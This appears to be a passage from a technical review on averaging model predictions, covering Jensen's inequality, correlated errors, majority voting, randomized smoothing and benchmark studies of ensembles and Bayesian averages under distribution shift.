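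Whether a movement in the features changes a model's answer depends on how far they start from the decision boundary, as well as on the size of the movement. Features from models pretrained on tissue images moved about as much as those from general-purpose models, but the tissue models changed their answers less often because their features started further from the boundaries. In the largest dataset, the movement towards the boundary was bigger than the distance to it for 9.9 percent of patches with the tissue models and 33.9 percent with the general-purpose models.

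Among the patches whose label changed, entropy and distance were poor predictors of whether the change was a correction or a new error, with an AUC of about 0.56.

Under distribution shift, the most important limit is that the views share everything the policy doesn't change. For example, rotating a badly stained slide leaves the same bad stain in every view. If the stain misleads the network in the same way each time, the predictions are similar and the variation is small. Averaging over separately trained networks varies what each network learned, but they all learned from the same training slides. Wang and colleagues also combined the variation from views and dropout by drawing a new view and a new dropout pattern for every run, so the entropy covers both. Measuring how much comes from each requires running several views with the same dropout pattern, or several patterns on the same view.

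## Mathematical results on averaging

The most basic results about averaging hold for any set of predictions, whether from rotated images or separately trained networks, and on any test data, including images from a new scanner. However, they guarantee less than people often assume.

### The average and its members

Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are both convex functions of the predicted probabilities, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never runs below the curve. For any convex score ℓ, Jensen's inequality gives

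ℓ(p̄) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m ℓ(p_m), where p̄ = (1/M) Σ_m p_m

The left side is the score of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the mean score of its M members. The averaged prediction therefore scores at least as well as its members do on average. This holds for each individual test case, whatever the correct answer is.

For the Brier score B, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, give the exact size of the gain:

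(1/M) Σ_m B(p_m) − B(p̄) = Σ_k Var(p_k)

The right side is the variance among the members' probabilities for class k, summed over the classes. The equation follows from the rule that the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The correct answer doesn't affect the variance because it is the same for all members, so one can compute the gain without labels.

In an invented example, a network sees three views of an image and gives the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3:

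| | Correct class | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| View 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Mean of the three rows above | | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The three predictions have a mean Brier score of 0.44, and their average has a score of 0.32, which is 0.12 lower. The three probabilities for one class differ from their mean by 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so their variance is 0.06. The other class has the same variance, and the two variances add up to the 0.12 improvement.

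Whether averaging helped the user depends on which view was the untransformed image. Averaging turned a wrong answer into a right one if it was view 3, but made the Brier score sixteen times worse if it was view 1. Jensen's inequality holds in both cases because it only compares the score of the averaged prediction with 0.44, the mean score of the members. It doesn't guarantee that averaging will do better than the best member or the untransformed input.

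In *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, Kimura (2024) proves the squared-error version of the result for test-time augmentation. Kimura summarizes it as a comparison with the original model, but the proof uses the mean error over all the views. If a policy produces very poor views, that mean is high, so averaging can have a lower error than the mean without improving on the original model.

In *Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes*, Kimura and Bondell (2024) trained a small network on 50 handwritten digits and repeated this ten times with different digits. Its average accuracy was 62.1 percent on untransformed test images and 47.3 percent on images rotated by 20 degrees. Averaging the network's predictions for the two versions of each image gave 60.2 percent, which is higher than the mean of the two accuracies, 54.7 percent, but lower than the accuracy on the untransformed images.

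Adding a third view, rotated by 20 degrees in the other direction, raised the accuracy to 62.5 percent, although that view alone reached only 47.5 percent. A noisy copy as a fourth view raised it to 63.6 percent. Testing each transformation alone and dropping the worst therefore can't identify the best policy. The differences are small compared with the spread of 2 to 5 percentage points between the ten trials, so the exact order of the policies may not be reliable.

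Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex function of the probabilities. For example, if there are two classes and three views give the correct one probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, two of the three predictions are right, but the averaged prediction is wrong because the average is 0.37.

### More diversity is not always better

Kimura writes the variance identity as the mean error of the views minus their "ambiguity", a measure of how much they differ. More diverse views therefore lower the error of the average if their own errors stay the same, but not necessarily otherwise. For example, three views that all give the correct class a probability of 0.6 have no diversity, and their average has a Brier score of 0.32, the same as the average of three views that give it 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. In the second set, the gain of 0.12 from averaging only offsets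 the views' higher mean error. A stronger transformation usually increases both the views' errors and their diversity, and the formula can't be used to predict which will grow faster.

With only two views that each return a label without a probability, diversity doesn't improve accuracy. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) codes the two labels as −1 and 1, averages them, and splits the squared-error risk of the average into the accuracy of the single views and their diversity. When the views disagree, the average is 0, which this measure counts as a quarter of an error, compared with a mean of half an error for the single views. This reduction isn't a gain in accuracy, because 0 corresponds to neither class. If the user breaks the tie with a coin flip, the expected error rate is exactly the mean of the two views' error rates. Averaging probabilities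 instead of labels lets the more confident view decide, which helps only if that view is right more often.

### Why averages are less confident

In the worked example, the members' mean entropy is 0.54, and the entropy of their averaged prediction is 0.67. The difference is the disagreement term from the entropy formula above. This term is never negative, so averaging never makes a prediction more certain than its members are on average. Confidence also falls, from a mean of 0.73 to 0.6.

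The Brier score makes it possible to work out when this loss of confidence is good. Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction by

U = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

U is also the average Brier score the prediction would receive if its probabilities were correct. Over many cases, a model is therefore overconfident overall if its mean Brier score is above its mean U, and underconfident if it is below.

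Let V be the variance among the members, summed over the classes. Averaging lowers the Brier score by V and raises U by V, so the difference B − U falls by 2V. For two classes, half of this difference is the "Deviation from Calibration" of Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. The table shows three invented models with V = 0.06:

| Members | Mean B and U of the members | B and U of the average | The average is |
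|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.42 and 0.30 | 0.36 and 0.36 | balanced |
| Balanced | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.30 and 0.42 | underconfident |
| Underconfident | 0.30 and 0.42 | 0.24 and 0.48 | more underconfident |

The Brier score improves by the same amount in every row, while the effect on calibration is different each time. (Equal B and U do not prove calibration, since overconfidence on some cases can cancel underconfidence on others.)

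Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging can worsen calibration in practice. They trained networks with mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to leave networks underconfident. On CIFAR-100, averaging 20 networks sampled by Monte Carlo dropout raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.049 to 0.091. With SWAG, it rose from 0.033 to 0.055. The ECE also rose on CIFAR-10, but by less.

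An average of calibrated members can still be miscalibrated. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which two classifiers each assign a probability of 0.25 or 0.75 to the positive class, and the four combinations are equally common. Cases are never positive when both classifiers give 0.25, always positive when both give 0.75, and positive half the time when they disagree. Each classifier alone is calibrated, but their average returns 0.25 where the true rate is 0 and 0.75 where it is 1. Averaging therefore raises the ECE from 0 to 0.125, although it improves the Brier score from 0.375 to 0.313. When two partly independent classifiers agree, their agreement is additional evidence and should make the combined prediction more confident than either one, but a plain average can't be more confident than its most confident member.

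*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) shows that if the members and their average are all calibrated, meaning that mean confidence equals accuracy for each, the average can't be more accurate than the members are on average. This is because the average's confidence can't exceed the members' mean confidence. Therefore, if averaging calibrated networks does raise accuracy, the averaged prediction must be underconfident.

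Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the predictions first and then fitting a single temperature to the average. On small training sets, this could halve the ECE of a standard deep ensemble. The advice is riskier under distribution shift. When they grouped CIFAR-10 test images by distance from a small training set, overconfidence increased with distance. A temperature that makes an underconfident average more confident on familiar images will also make it more confident on unfamiliar ones, where the lower confidence may have been useful.

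### Correlated errors

The variance identity concerns predictions for one case. A second result concerns how far the average varies around its own mean from one case, or one random draw, to the next. Suppose that M predictions of a quantity each have an error with variance s², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average has M terms of size s² and M(M − 1) terms of size r·s², all divided by M²:

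Var = (1/M²) · [M s² + M(M − 1) r s²] = s² (r + (1 − r)/M)

If the errors are uncorrelated, r = 0 and the variance is s²/M, so ten predictions reduce it to a tenth. Otherwise, it can't fall below r·s², however many predictions the user adds. The table gives the variance that remains as a share of s²:

| Predictions | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.71 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
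| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The column for 0.71 uses a correlation measured by Hu (2026) in *Invariant Transformation and Resampling based Epistemic-Uncertainty Reduction*, for a neural network that recovers transmitted symbols from the signals of several antennas. Reversing the sign of both the received signal and the description of the radio channel leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the network can process each case twice. The two outputs' errors had a variance of 0.385 and a correlation of 0.71. The formula predicts a variance of 0.385 × 0.855 = 0.33 for the average of the two outputs, which matches Hu's measurement. The share of wrong symbols fell from 5.7 to 5.1 percent. If further transformations had equally correlated errors, the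 variance would stay above 0.27 however many were averaged.

Hu also explains that errors are more correlated across views when the received signal is very noisy, because most of them come from the noise, which is the same in every view. Averaging helps more with a clean signal, because the remaining errors come from the network's imperfect training and differ more between views. By the same reasoning, extra views of a very blurred scan should help little.

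Kimura derives the 1/M reduction for test-time augmentation by assuming that the views' errors are uncorrelated with mean zero, but notes that the real correlations will be very high because one network makes all the predictions. Kimura and Hu both give a formula for the weights that minimize the error of the average, which requires inverting the matrix of error correlations. When the views are nearly interchangeable, that matrix is close to singular, so small mistakes in estimating the correlations can change the weights a lot. In Kimura's simulations of sets of transformations with random errors, removing one transformation left the average no worse in 38 percent of trials when the correlation was 0.33, and in 49 percent when it was 0.99.

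### Shared bias

Errors can also have a mean other than zero. If all the predictions have the same bias b, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + s² (r + (1 − r)/M)

M appears only in the variance term, so averaging doesn't change the bias. In an invented example, a network measures tumour diameters on eight views of each scan. On the familiar scanner it has no bias, each estimate has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, and the errors on any two views have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging reduces the mean squared error from 4 to 2.25, and the typical error from 2 to 1.5 millimetres. A new scanner then blurs the edges of tumours, which adds 3 millimetres to every estimate. Averaging now reduces the mean squared error only from 13 to 11.25, and the typical error from 3.6 to 3.4 millimetres.

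The disagreement between views doesn't reveal this problem, because their expected variance around their own mean, s²(1 − r), is 2 on both scanners.

Predictions on different views can also have different biases, and the bias of their average is the mean of those biases. This may be why two opposite rotations worked better than one in Kimura and Bondell's experiment. A network that tends to mistake clockwise-tilted digits for one class may mistake counterclockwise-tilted digits for another. If the predictions on the transformed views all err in the same direction, averaging can add a bias, and *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* reports systematic failures of this kind on medical images.

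### The majority-vote argument

People often justify averaging with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about juries. If M voters choose between two answers and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority of an odd number of voters is wrong with probability

Σ_{k > M/2} C(M, k) e^k (1 − e)^(M−k)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of M. With three voters and e = 0.40, the majority is wrong if exactly two voters are wrong (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288) or all three are (0.4³ = 0.064). The error therefore falls from 0.40 to 0.352. With eleven voters it is 0.25, with 101 it is about 0.02, and it approaches zero as the number grows.

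*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: the voters are equally competent, better than chance and independent, and each votes for exactly one of two answers. If the voters are worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With e = 0.60, for example, three votes raise the error to 0.648.

Majority voting over random views of an image can reduce accuracy even when a classifier is right 70 percent of the time overall. All the votes for a test image concern that image, so the result depends on how often the classifier is right on random views of it. Suppose that a network classifies 45 percent of images correctly on every view, and that on each of the other images it is right on 45 percent of views. Its accuracy with a single random view is about 70 percent. With very many views per image, the majority is right on the 45 percent of easy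 images and wrong on all the rest, so voting reduces accuracy to 45 percent.

Averaging can also improve accuracy only up to a limit. If a random view is right with probability 0.9 on 80 percent of images and 0.2 on the others, voting over unlimited views raises accuracy from 76 to 80 percent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of votes grows, the error approaches the probability of a situation in which most voters are wrong. Distribution shift can make such situations more common, for example when a new stain makes one cell type look like another in every view.

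Independence fails for the same reason, since voters who find the same cases difficult make correlated errors. One can express the correlation as an effective number of independent votes,

M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1) r)

which is the variance formula rearranged: the average of M correlated votes has the same variance as the average of M_eff independent ones. With r = 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten, in terms of how little their average varies.

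Even separately built models can make highly correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. In Kohli's simulation, independent voters with the same error rates reached about 94 percent accuracy, but the actual panel reached 72.0 percent. The best single model reached 71.8 percent, and on two further datasets the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. On the first dataset, the models were wrong about 9 percent of the time even when all nine agreed. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous to people, so some of the shared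 error Kohli counts may be reasonable readings that the human majority rejected.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how low the error can go with unlimited voters. They give each voter a hidden score for each case, which makes the voter wrong when it falls below a threshold, and assume that the scores of any two voters have correlation ρ. If each voter has accuracy α, the lowest possible error is

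Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80 percent and ρ = 0.5, this is 11.7 percent. Voting can reduce the error from 20 percent to that level but no further, even with the best possible rule for combining the votes. The formula depends on the assumed bell-shaped scores and equal correlations, so it is better as an illustration than as a forecast.

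Majority voting can improve accuracy even when the voters' errors are correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers of speakers in city council meetings, all built on one model but with different inputs, which is similar to running a fixed model on several views. Between 24 and 30 percent of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and their majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time, more often than any of the three. Partly separate errors were enough for a gain, but not for the rapid improvement that Condorcet's formula predicts. Relying on that prediction requires direct evidence that the errors are independent. *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024) applies the vote argument to views of one image but checks it on different images with the same label, so it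 does not provide that evidence.

### When a transformation preserves the label

Test-time augmentation also has a Bayesian interpretation, which resembles Wang and colleagues' model of how a scan comes about. Kimura and Bondell treat the views as draws from a mixture,

p(y|x) = Σ_k π_k p(y | T_k(x), w)

in which π_k is the weight of transformation k. They estimate the π_k with variational Bayes, which turns the search for an approximate posterior into an optimization problem. Transformations that explain the labels poorly then receive low weights.

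Because the network's weights are fixed, this mixture covers uncertainty about how the image came about but not about what the network should have learned, so it is not a Bayesian model average. It also depends on the assumption that transformed copies scatter evenly around the original image. This is roughly true for weak random noise but not for a 20-degree rotation, which moves every image in the same direction.

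Hu gives a stricter definition of a valid transformation. In the radio problem, a transformation is invariant if the transformed channel, transmitted signal and noise have the same distributions as the originals. For image classification, this means that the transformed image must have the same correct answer and that transformed images must be as common in the test data as the originals. Turning a "6" upside down violates the first condition. Rotating a digit by 20 degrees keeps the answer but violates the second, since people seldom write at that angle. Rotating a patch of tissue by 90 degrees satisfies both, because tissue under a microscope has no right way up.

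If both conditions hold, the transformed test set is statistically the same as the original, so any network has the same expected score on both. Hu's network had an error rate of 5.7 percent with and without the change of sign. Jensen's inequality alone guarantees only that the averaged prediction scores at least as well as its members do on average. When the members' expected scores also equal that of the untransformed input, averaging can't make the expected Brier score or negative log-likelihood worse than a single run on that input.

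This stronger guarantee can hold under distribution shift because its conditions concern the test data. A new scanner or stain does not give tissue a preferred orientation, so averaging over the eight orientations remains safe by these two scores, even if the network is badly wrong on the new slides. Averaging can still make calibration or accuracy worse, or change a good prediction on an individual slide. Many popular transformations don't meet the conditions. A crop shows less of the scene than the original image, and adding noise makes a copy noisier than the test images.

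### Randomized smoothing

Added noise does allow a different kind of guarantee. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier f on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Every pixel value receives its own random noise with standard deviation σ. Earlier researchers had already proved that the answer of g is stable under small changes to the input, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit. If the most common class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the answer stays the same for every change to the input with a length below

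R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1. For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. If p_A were 0.99 and p_B were 0.01, R would be 1.16.

The proof looks for the classifier that a change could harm most. With two classes, suppose one only knows that f gives class A on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies. When the input moves by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The worst possible classifier has a flat decision boundary at a right angle to the movement, and the share of copies in class A falls to

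Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )

This is above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Because the proof covers the worst classifier, it applies to any network. The radius can't be larger without further knowledge of f, since the worst classifier changes its prediction just beyond it. A later, more general result, which Cohen and colleagues mention, gives the same kind of bound for averaged probabilities instead of votes.

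No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from samples. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of issuing a false certificate. If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Predicting without a certificate used about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12 percent of images.

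Cohen and colleagues also had to train the network on noisy images, because a network that has never seen images with this much noise may not recognize them. The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the best network for a radius of 0.5 classified 67 percent of images correctly and gave a correct answer certified at that radius for 49 percent. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 percent.

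These radii are tiny compared with most distribution shifts. A change of length 1 can alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Raising every value by one step gives a change of length √150,528 / 255 = 1.52, which is outside a radius of 1 but invisible to most people. A different scanner, stain or camera changes nearly every pixel, usually by many steps.

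The certificate was designed for attacks, which are small changes made to an image to fool the network. It guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius R, but that answer may be wrong. If the network misclassifies an image from a new scanner under most of the noise, smoothing will certify the error. A certificate for the old scanner's image of the same slide would help only if the two images differed by less than R, and a hospital that has replaced its scanner usually has no old image to compare.

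## Benchmark experiments with averages over models

The certificates of randomized smoothing do not cover changes as large as heavy blur or a new scanner, so researchers have to test averaging under such changes experimentally. In most of these experiments, they train networks on a standard dataset and test them on altered copies of its test images, which keep their correct labels.

### A benchmark with graded shifts

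Ovadia and colleagues published the first large comparison of this kind in 2019. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, then tested the networks on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of intensity. They also rotated and shifted the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and randomly replaced category values in 37 million records of online advertisements.

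The comparison included an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles of ten networks. It also included stochastic variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the weights and samples from it, and two methods that reduce computation by applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. The table gives results over the 80 altered test sets. On a quarter of these sets, the expected calibration error (ECE) was above the upper quartile.

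| Method | CIFAR-10: median ECE | Upper quartile | Median Brier score | ImageNet: median ECE | Upper quartile | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |
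| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |

(These Brier scores are too large to have been divided by the number of classes, although the formula in the paper includes that division.)

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Deep ensembles had the highest accuracy on shifted images and the best Brier scores. Their advantage in calibration was clearest on the harder test sets. Dropout had a slightly lower median ECE on CIFAR-10, but its upper quartile was 0.174, against the ensemble's 0.110. On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than the ordinary network but had a worse Brier score, which also depends on how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

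Good calibration on ordinary test data did not persist under distribution shift. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered and mildly corrupted images, but its ECE rose steeply as the corruption grew stronger. On the shifted advertising data, temperature scaling fitted to unshifted data raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

The advertising data are also an exception to the success of deep ensembles. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the ordinary network's 0.097, and dropout's was lower, at 0.085. Dropout also had a better Brier score than the ensemble when random values replaced more than 60 percent of the categories. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score under strong shifts. It was not as successful on the larger problems, and Ovadia and colleagues found it hard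 to get working on ImageNet.

Ovadia and colleagues ran a test on DNA sequences that mixed ten classes of bacteria from the training data with 60 unfamiliar ones. Deep ensembles did best, but fewer than 65 percent of their predictions made with at least 90 percent confidence were correct. This is a harsher test than covariate shift because no answer can be correct for an unfamiliar class.

Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five networks, although adding more, up to 50, still helped a little. To check whether an ensemble does better only because it has more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong shifts.

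### A better Bayesian average with worse predictions

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a close approximation to the Bayesian model average handled distribution shift worse than deep ensembles and dropout, which approximate it only roughly. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method that comes closest to sampling from the true posterior.

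With a 20-layer network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. On the most strongly pixelated images, however, it classified only 44 percent correctly, compared with 69 percent for the MAP solution.

Izmailov and colleagues then ran a wider set of tests with smaller networks, comparing the Bayesian average with a MAP solution and a deep ensemble of ten networks. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average beat the deep ensemble on ordinary images but did worse than even the single MAP solution on most corruptions, and it was especially vulnerable to noise. On MNIST digits with altered brightness or added fog, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing, while the deep ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90 percent. When convolutional networks (which slide small filters across the image) moved from handwritten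 digits to photographed house numbers, the Bayesian averages were nearly 20 points less accurate than the MAP solution.

The Bayesian average lost some comparisons with the MAP solution, but it was competitive on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. It beat the MAP solution, though not the deep ensemble, on photographs from another dataset that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10. These comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the Bayesian average was suitably uncertain about its wrong answers.

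### Why pixels that are always black matter

The corner pixels of MNIST images are black, with a value of zero, in every training example. In a fully connected network, each neuron in the first layer computes

z_j = φ( Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j )

where x_i is the value of pixel i, w_ij is the weight between that pixel and neuron j, b_j is a constant that training also adjusts, and φ is a nonlinear function. If x_i is always zero, the product x_i w_ij is zero whatever the weight is. The training data therefore provide no information about w_ij.

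Izmailov and colleagues state the consequence as a lemma. Suppose that pixel i is zero in every training image and that the prior treats w_ij as independent of all the other weights W′. Then

p(w_ij, W′ | D) = p(W′ | D) · p(w_ij)

The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood doesn't depend on w_ij, and the prior splits into a factor for w_ij and a factor for everything else, so the posterior splits in the same way. The posterior for w_ij therefore stays identical to its prior, however much training data there is.

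The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, so each sampled network has random weights on the dead pixels. These weights have no effect while the pixels stay black. If noise or fog brightens the pixels, the network multiplies their values by the random weights and passes the result to later layers.

As an invented example, suppose that 200 dead pixels all rise to 0.5 and that the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1. The disturbance to each first-layer neuron has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √200 = 0.71. The MAP solution instead sets the weights on these pixels to zero, their most probable value under the prior, so the lit pixels have no effect on the network.

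The disturbance is positive as often as negative, so averaging over many sampled networks cancels it in a model that is linear in its weights, where the Bayesian average and the MAP solution give the same mean prediction. Most neural networks, however, use a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the disturbance doesn't cancel. If a neuron's input would otherwise be exactly zero, a disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.71 gives an average output of 0.71/√(2π), or about 0.28. Sampling more networks gives a more precise estimate of this shifted output but doesn't remove the shift.

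Dead pixels are a special case of a more general problem. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training. The network's output then depends only on the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, so the data don't constrain the difference, w₁ − w₂. If noise makes the two pixels differ, a sampled network multiplies their difference by a random number. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same happens for any linear relation that holds throughout the training inputs, provided the first-layer weights and constants have independent Gaussian priors of equal variance.

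They tested this explanation on MNIST by finding the directions in which the training images vary most and least. Along the directions with almost no variation, the sampled weights had nearly the same distribution as the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 directions of least variation harmed the Bayesian average but hardly affected the MAP solution. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

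A convolutional network uses the same filter everywhere in the image, so other parts of the image still inform a filter weight when the corner pixels are black. The linear relations that matter are those that hold within every small patch of the training images. Noise tends to break these relations, while rotations and shifts tend to preserve them, which fits the pattern of failures.

### Why ordinary training escapes

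MAP training avoids the problem because its penalty on large weights pulls any weight that isn't needed to fit the data towards zero. Without a penalty, the weights on dead pixels stay at their random starting values, so deep ensemble members trained that way would presumably have some of the same trouble. With the penalty, a deep ensemble is an average of several MAP solutions and shares their robustness. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also stay close to ordinary training, which helps explain why they often do well under distribution shift.

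These results complicate Wilson and Izmailov's argument that one should judge deep ensembles by how closely they approximate the Bayesian integral, because on these shifts the closer approximation often gave worse predictions. The fault can lie in the prior rather than in Bayesian averaging itself. The training data don't determine the weights on dead pixels, and the posterior correctly reflects this. But under the prior, a pixel at the edge of every image is just as likely to matter as one in the middle.

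Izmailov and colleagues accordingly changed the prior. Their EmpCov prior for the first-layer weights is

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. A pixel that never varies has zero variance in Σ, so its weight has a prior variance of only ε and stays near zero. The same applies to the difference between two pixels that are always equal. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

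EmpCov improved the Bayesian average on most shifts, particularly noise, and made it competitive with deep ensembles on images from other datasets. The average was still less accurate than the MAP solution on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. EmpCov helped convolutional networks on MNIST only a little, and Izmailov and colleagues proposed a second prior that limits the sum of each filter's weights. This prior addresses corruptions that change the average brightness, because a filter whose weights sum to zero gives the same output when every pixel in a patch brightens by the same amount.

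Other changes helped less. Priors that allow more extreme weights did not solve the problem, and neither did "cold" posteriors, which concentrate on the most probable weight settings. Cold posteriors helped with some kinds of noise but did worse on changes of brightness. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes so much computation that even the small networks needed several hours on eight graphics cards, so the direct evidence is limited to small models and datasets.

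### A posterior that depends on the test input

In a standard Bayesian neural network, the posterior is fixed once training ends. A test image with lit corners doesn't change the distribution of the sampled weights, even though it shows that weights the training data left undetermined now matter. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, propose a prior that depends on both the training inputs and the test input x*:

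p(θ | x₁, …, x_N, x*) ∝ exp( Σ_y [ Σ_i log p(y | x_i, θ) + log p(y | x*, θ) ] )

Here θ stands for the weights and y runs over all possible answers. The formula treats every input as if it had appeared once with each possible label. With two classes, an input contributes log p + log(1 − p), which is −1.39 if the network gives both classes a probability of 0.5 and −4.62 if it gives one of them 0.99. The prior therefore favours weights that make uncertain predictions. The likelihood uses the real labels to move the predictions on the training inputs towards the correct answers, but the test input has no label to move its prediction directly.

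One test input adds only a single term to a sum over the whole training set, so it has little effect on weights that the training data already determine, but it can have a large effect on weights that they don't. Slavutsky and Blei give an example in which one of two input features is constant in training, so its weight is interchangeable with the model's constant term. Adding a test input with a different value of that feature means the two are no longer interchangeable. The same kind of linear relation causes problems in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments.

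Computing a new posterior for each test case would be slow, so the method, called VIDS, trains a second network in advance. It takes the features of the test input and a summary of the training inputs, and returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the last-layer weights. At test time, VIDS samples weights from this Gaussian and averages the predictions, with no further training.

The second network needs examples of shifted inputs to train on. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing many small random samples from the training set, some of which differ from the full set by chance. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the test distribution. Their main result assumes that the test inputs come from regions that the training data cover, which may not be true of inputs from a new scanner.

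VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six image-classification experiments. Three used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and three used photographs of faces in which, for example, the proportion of people with pale skin changed between training and testing. However, about 10 percent of the training images came from the type that dominated the test set, so the shifts were not entirely new to the network. Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS with three methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data, but not with deep ensembles. The experiments on real data measured classification accuracy and regression error. Only the simulations tested calibration, so there is little evidence that VIDS gives better uncertainty estimates on real shifted data.

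### Does disagreement between networks detect shift?

Abe and colleagues found that disagreement among members contributes less to the success of deep ensembles than is commonly thought. The usual explanation is that members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Abe and colleagues measured diversity by the variance among the ensemble members' probabilities, which was higher on shifted images, as expected. But the members were also individually less certain on those images, so the researchers compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain.

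The difference in diversity then nearly vanished for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. It was at most a few percent or not statistically significant. The shifted images included new photographs collected by the original procedure, photographs of the same classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images.

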